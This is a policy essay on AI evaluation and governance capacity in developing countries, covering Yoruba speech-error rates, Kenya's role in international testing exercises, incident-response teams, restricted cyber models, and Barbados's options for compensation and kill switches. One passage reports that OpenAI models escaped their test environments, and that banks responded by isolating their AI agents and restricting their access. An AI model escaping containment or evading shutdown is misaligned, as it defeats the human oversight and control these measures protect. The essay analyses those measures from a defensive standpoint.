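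The reported gap in speech recognition is much larger. Leading systems had error rates of under 6% in English and over 60% in Yoruba, according to the Gates Foundation's Goalkeepers 2026 report, as cited in Gulf News' *Global leaders call for more funding to help developing countries* (2026). If these rates are per word, a system would get about one word wrong in a 20-word English sentence and at least twelve wrong in a Yoruba sentence of the same length.

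Gulf News does not name the systems or describe the recordings. Yoruba transcripts are also hard to score, because Yoruba spelling marks tone and a scorer may count a missing tone mark as a wrong word. Even if half the errors were missing tone marks, the systems would still get about 30% of words wrong. This is a safety problem for a telephone health line, because a chatbot cannot respond to a symptom that the transcript leaves out.

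Language also affects the cost of testing. Companies usually charge by the token, and Schlaepfer (2026) points out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that languages with little digital text often need more tokens than English for the same content. Ireri and colleagues' minimum price implies $500 of model use, which would pay for half as many tests in Luganda as in English if Luganda needs twice as many tokens. Translating the questions into English only partly solves the problem, because some of the loss in performance remains.

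Nobody will test AI models in every language soon. According to Digital Watch, Chenai Chair, director of the Masakhane African Language Hub, said in New Delhi that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that the hub works on 50 of them. A health ministry could start by testing chatbots in the languages patients already use with them.

### What changes when a hospital deploys a model

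At this step the nurse faces what Orembo calls deployment risks. For example, if the start-up connected its chatbot to an out-of-date drug list, it could tell her the wrong dose even though the model worked as its developer intended. Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole AI systems, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The advice includes using realistic test environments and checking how a system reaches a result as well as the result itself.

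Some harms depend on who uses the product at home. Chair warned that a farming tool with a male voice could increase violence against women in places with severe gender inequality. A developer in California would be unlikely to think of testing for that, but a local women's group might quickly raise it.

A single test before purchase is not enough either, because developers update their models. At the same New Delhi session, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, called for continuous evaluation and said the difficulty was sustaining it across thousands of languages. A hospital could do this on a small scale by keeping 100 medical questions with agreed answers and putting them to the model again after each update. The computing would cost very little, but a clinician who speaks the language would have to check the replies.

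France's evaluation institute has useful advice for places where such people are scarce. The UK institute reports that the French institute recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform, then starting with lightweight checks. The Ugandan hospital might therefore test only the questions where a wrong answer would lead it to reject the chatbot.

### Who can test frontier models

The network of government testing bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is still the only African member and the only developing country. India does not belong, although the network has tested models in Hindi and Telugu.

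Adan and colleagues examined what each member did in the network's three published testing exercises. They distinguished control over a test's design from control over the compute, money and model access needed to run it.

| Exercise | Led by | Kenya's documented role |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom and Singapore | None, because the report names only the leaders |
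| Several languages, February 2025 | Singapore | Checked answers in Swahili and wrote the Swahili analysis |
| AI agents, July 2025 | Singapore and the United Kingdom | Wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and checked test data |

Kenya gained more say over content, but the published records never show its institute running a model. Four institutes contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise without leading it, and of these only Kenya's did not run models. The records don't show Canada running a model in any of the exercises either, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. The documents also do not show whether Kenya wanted a larger role.

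This division of work is efficient for a single exercise, since one institute can run the same test in ten languages. But it could leave Kenya unable to repeat the Swahili test when a new model comes out. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025, so the network has published no Swahili results for 2026 models.

Adan and colleagues also studied twelve evaluation projects concerned with Africa. Evaluators were highly independent in only two, one run by Sunbird AI in Uganda and one by a South African team that measured sentiment in local languages. Both teams controlled their test design and resources. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

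Some studies needed little computing hardware. Sunbird used about 20 hours of chip time for one of its speech studies, which would cost around $60 at $3 an hour. A team led from Barcelona analysed ultrasound scans from five African countries on a single consumer-grade chip. African co-authors were credited for collecting the images but not for design or analysis. These cases suggest that some African institutions need trained evaluators and a leading role in the research more urgently than a large computing cluster.

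Access to models before their release is harder to get than computing time. None of the African benchmarking teams documented such access, so their evidence came too late to affect release decisions. Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint exercise to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. Kenya, for example, could lead the Swahili part using rented chips.

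Countries that lack their own testers could also rely on one another. Paula Bogantes Zamora of Costa Rica told the Global Dialogue in July that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. She proposed shared terms, comparable risk categories and testing in several languages, so that countries would eventually recognize one another's test results. Uganda could then, for example, accept the results of a Kenyan test in Swahili instead of repeating it.

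Agreeing on shared terms will take some work. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, told the same session that "transparency" under one international standard means a model must be explainable, while under EU law it requires evidence such as system logs. A test that satisfies one definition may therefore not satisfy the other.

African countries are much better represented in the UN-backed training network. By February 2026, six of the 14 countries that had nominated institutions were African: Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. The network was launched in Geneva on 5 July, according to JKUAT, a Kenyan university and founding member. But membership does not give a country access to a developer's models.

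### Who can respond when something goes wrong

When an AI system causes harm, someone has to disconnect it, preserve the evidence, contact the developer and warn other users. Countries usually give this work to computer incident response teams. High-income countries have 500 such teams and low-income countries have six, according to a count Amandeep Singh Gill cited at a briefing before the Bridgetown summit.

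Global Issues reported that Gill attributed the figure to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. *Can AI do in a decade what might otherwise take a century?*, from globaldevpod, describes the report as largely about AI's promise, including how it could help where doctors and farm advisers are scarce. The public accounts of Gill's briefing do not define "team". The World Bank classes fewer than 100 economies as high-income, so 500 teams would mean more than five for each of them. The count therefore probably includes teams at banks, universities and companies as well as national ones. If it comes from a voluntary register, it may also miss unregistered teams in poor countries.

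The difference is still too large to dismiss. There are about 25 low-income countries, so six teams would be roughly one for every four. In its July report, the UN Panel warned that developing countries are disproportionately exposed to AI misuse because they have limited capacity to mitigate it, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026).

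After OpenAI's models escaped their test environments, several large and mid-sized American banks mounted a well-resourced response. They set up internal teams to find out how the escape had happened and whether their own systems had similar weaknesses, although no bank had been affected, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. The banks separated their own agents from critical systems, limited how long the agents could work and kept passwords out of their reach. They also need to record what an agent did and whether a person approved it.

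A small bank in Malawi could copy some of these measures at little cost, such as giving an AI agent fewer passwords and storing a log of its actions. But the bank would also need someone able to read the log if money starts disappearing at night. Frontier developers cannot do this for every customer, and without such a person the bank may not realise that an AI agent was responsible.

### Whether restricted cyber models leave poorer countries exposed

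Some frontier safety measures may make it harder for poorer countries to defend themselves against cyberattacks. Developers restrict access to their most capable cyber models because a model that finds weaknesses in software could help criminals. The same model could help a bank find and fix those weaknesses first. If only large American companies get access, a restriction meant to protect everyone would leave a bank in Malawi without this defensive tool.

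The bank may still benefit indirectly. If the maker of a widely used operating system finds a flaw with a restricted model and issues a fix, customers in Malawi can install it too. This does not help with software written for a single bank, or with old programs that nobody updates. A published fix also gives attackers clues about the flaw. If an American bank installs it in three days and the Malawian bank takes 60, the Malawian bank is exposed for 57 more days. Hindustan Times reported that even US banks have trouble fixing flaws fast enough now that AI tools help find them faster.

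Restrictions also work for only a limited time, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months overall. If defenders use those months to fix important software, everyone benefits. But a response team without early access gets the defensive tool only when an open model catches up, which is also when attackers get it.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which banks, government agencies or response teams in developing countries received restricted cyber models in 2026. Developers have a reason to keep the names of approved users private, since an attacker might try to steal those users' access. But developers could publish how many organisations they have approved in each country, and how many of these are banks, hospitals or response teams. Outsiders could then check whether low-income countries were getting any access.

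Access would help only if the recipient could act on the results. If a model found 300 flaws in a bank's systems and the bank's two engineers could fix five a week between them, the repairs would take 60 weeks, and the list would be valuable to attackers in the meantime. A regional response team could run the model for several banks, rank the flaws and help to fix the worst. The banks would not need direct access, so the developer would have fewer users to vet.

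Releasing the strongest cyber models to everyone would probably harm poor countries more than restricting access does. Criminals anywhere could use the models immediately, while a country with no response team would have few people able to use them for defence. But this is no reason to exclude the response teams that do exist. Six teams would be a small addition to any developer's list of approved users, though each would need careful vetting and secure computers.

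### Whether Barbados could enforce Mottley's proposals

At Bridgetown, Mia Mottley suggested compensation for harm caused by AI agents and a kill switch for buyers. Both would shift some of the burden to developers. UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules* shows that the question about a hacked Barbadian bank was hypothetical. Mottley did not present a draft law, so the details are still open.

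#### Making a laboratory pay

A contract would not cover the case she was asked about. Barbados can write compensation into a purchase contract, but an AI agent that breaks into a bank may belong to a developer that has never sold anything in the country. The bank would then have to sue under ordinary liability law.

The bank would first have to prove whose agent did it. The most useful evidence might be in the developer's logs, and a bank with no specialist investigators would struggle to show why it should see them. A law could help by requiring any developer that does business in Barbados to preserve logs and hand them over after a serious incident.

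Collecting the money would be harder. A Barbadian court could hear a case about damage in Barbados, but it could seize only what the developer owns there, which may be nothing. Courts in California and many other American states generally enforce a foreign court's award of compensation if that court had jurisdiction over the company and the trial was fair. They do not enforce foreign fines in the same way. Mottley would therefore do better to give victims a right to compensation than to rely on a regulator's penalties.

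Many victims would still lack the money to sue, and even a victim who could afford to sue might expect to lose money by doing so. If a bank lost $2 million, and a case cost $1.5 million with a 40% chance of recovering the full loss, the bank would recover only $800,000 on average. Compulsory insurance could pay some victims without a lawsuit, but a developer might leave a market as small as Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, instead of buying insurance for it. Macron's idea of tying market access to common safety principles would be more useful here, because a developer could not so easily leave a large group of countries.

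#### Switching a system off

A government can enforce the off switch more easily when it is the customer. Its contract could let it stop using a system at any time without penalty, keep its data and get help moving to another supplier. Officials could also keep control of the passwords that connect the AI system to tax or hospital records, so they could disconnect it without contacting the overseas supplier.

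Cutting off everyone in Barbados would require more cooperation. A developer can usually block users from a particular country, and the government could order internet providers to block the service, though some people would find a way around it. Neither step would stop a copy of an open-weight model running on a private computer. Blocking access in Barbados also would not stop an AI agent run from abroad from attacking the bank, because the agent does not need a Barbadian customer account, so the bank would have to isolate its own systems.

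Only the developer or its home government can reliably stop an AI agent running on servers in the United States. In July 2026, American lawmakers proposed giving their government the power to quickly order AI tools switched off if they threatened the public, according to Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). In September, however, the White House responded to calls for regulation with an accord that lets the companies police themselves, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026). Even if the US government gained the power, it would have no obligation to use it to protect a bank in Barbados. Barbados could ask each major developer for an emergency contact and a promise to answer within an hour.

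Switching off an essential system can hurt people. American banks are preparing backup plans to keep operating if they have to shut down an AI agent. A Barbadian hospital would need similar backups, such as printed dosing tables and staff who have practised working without the chatbot. The government could require a backup plan before signing the contract, and a donor could pay for the practice sessions.
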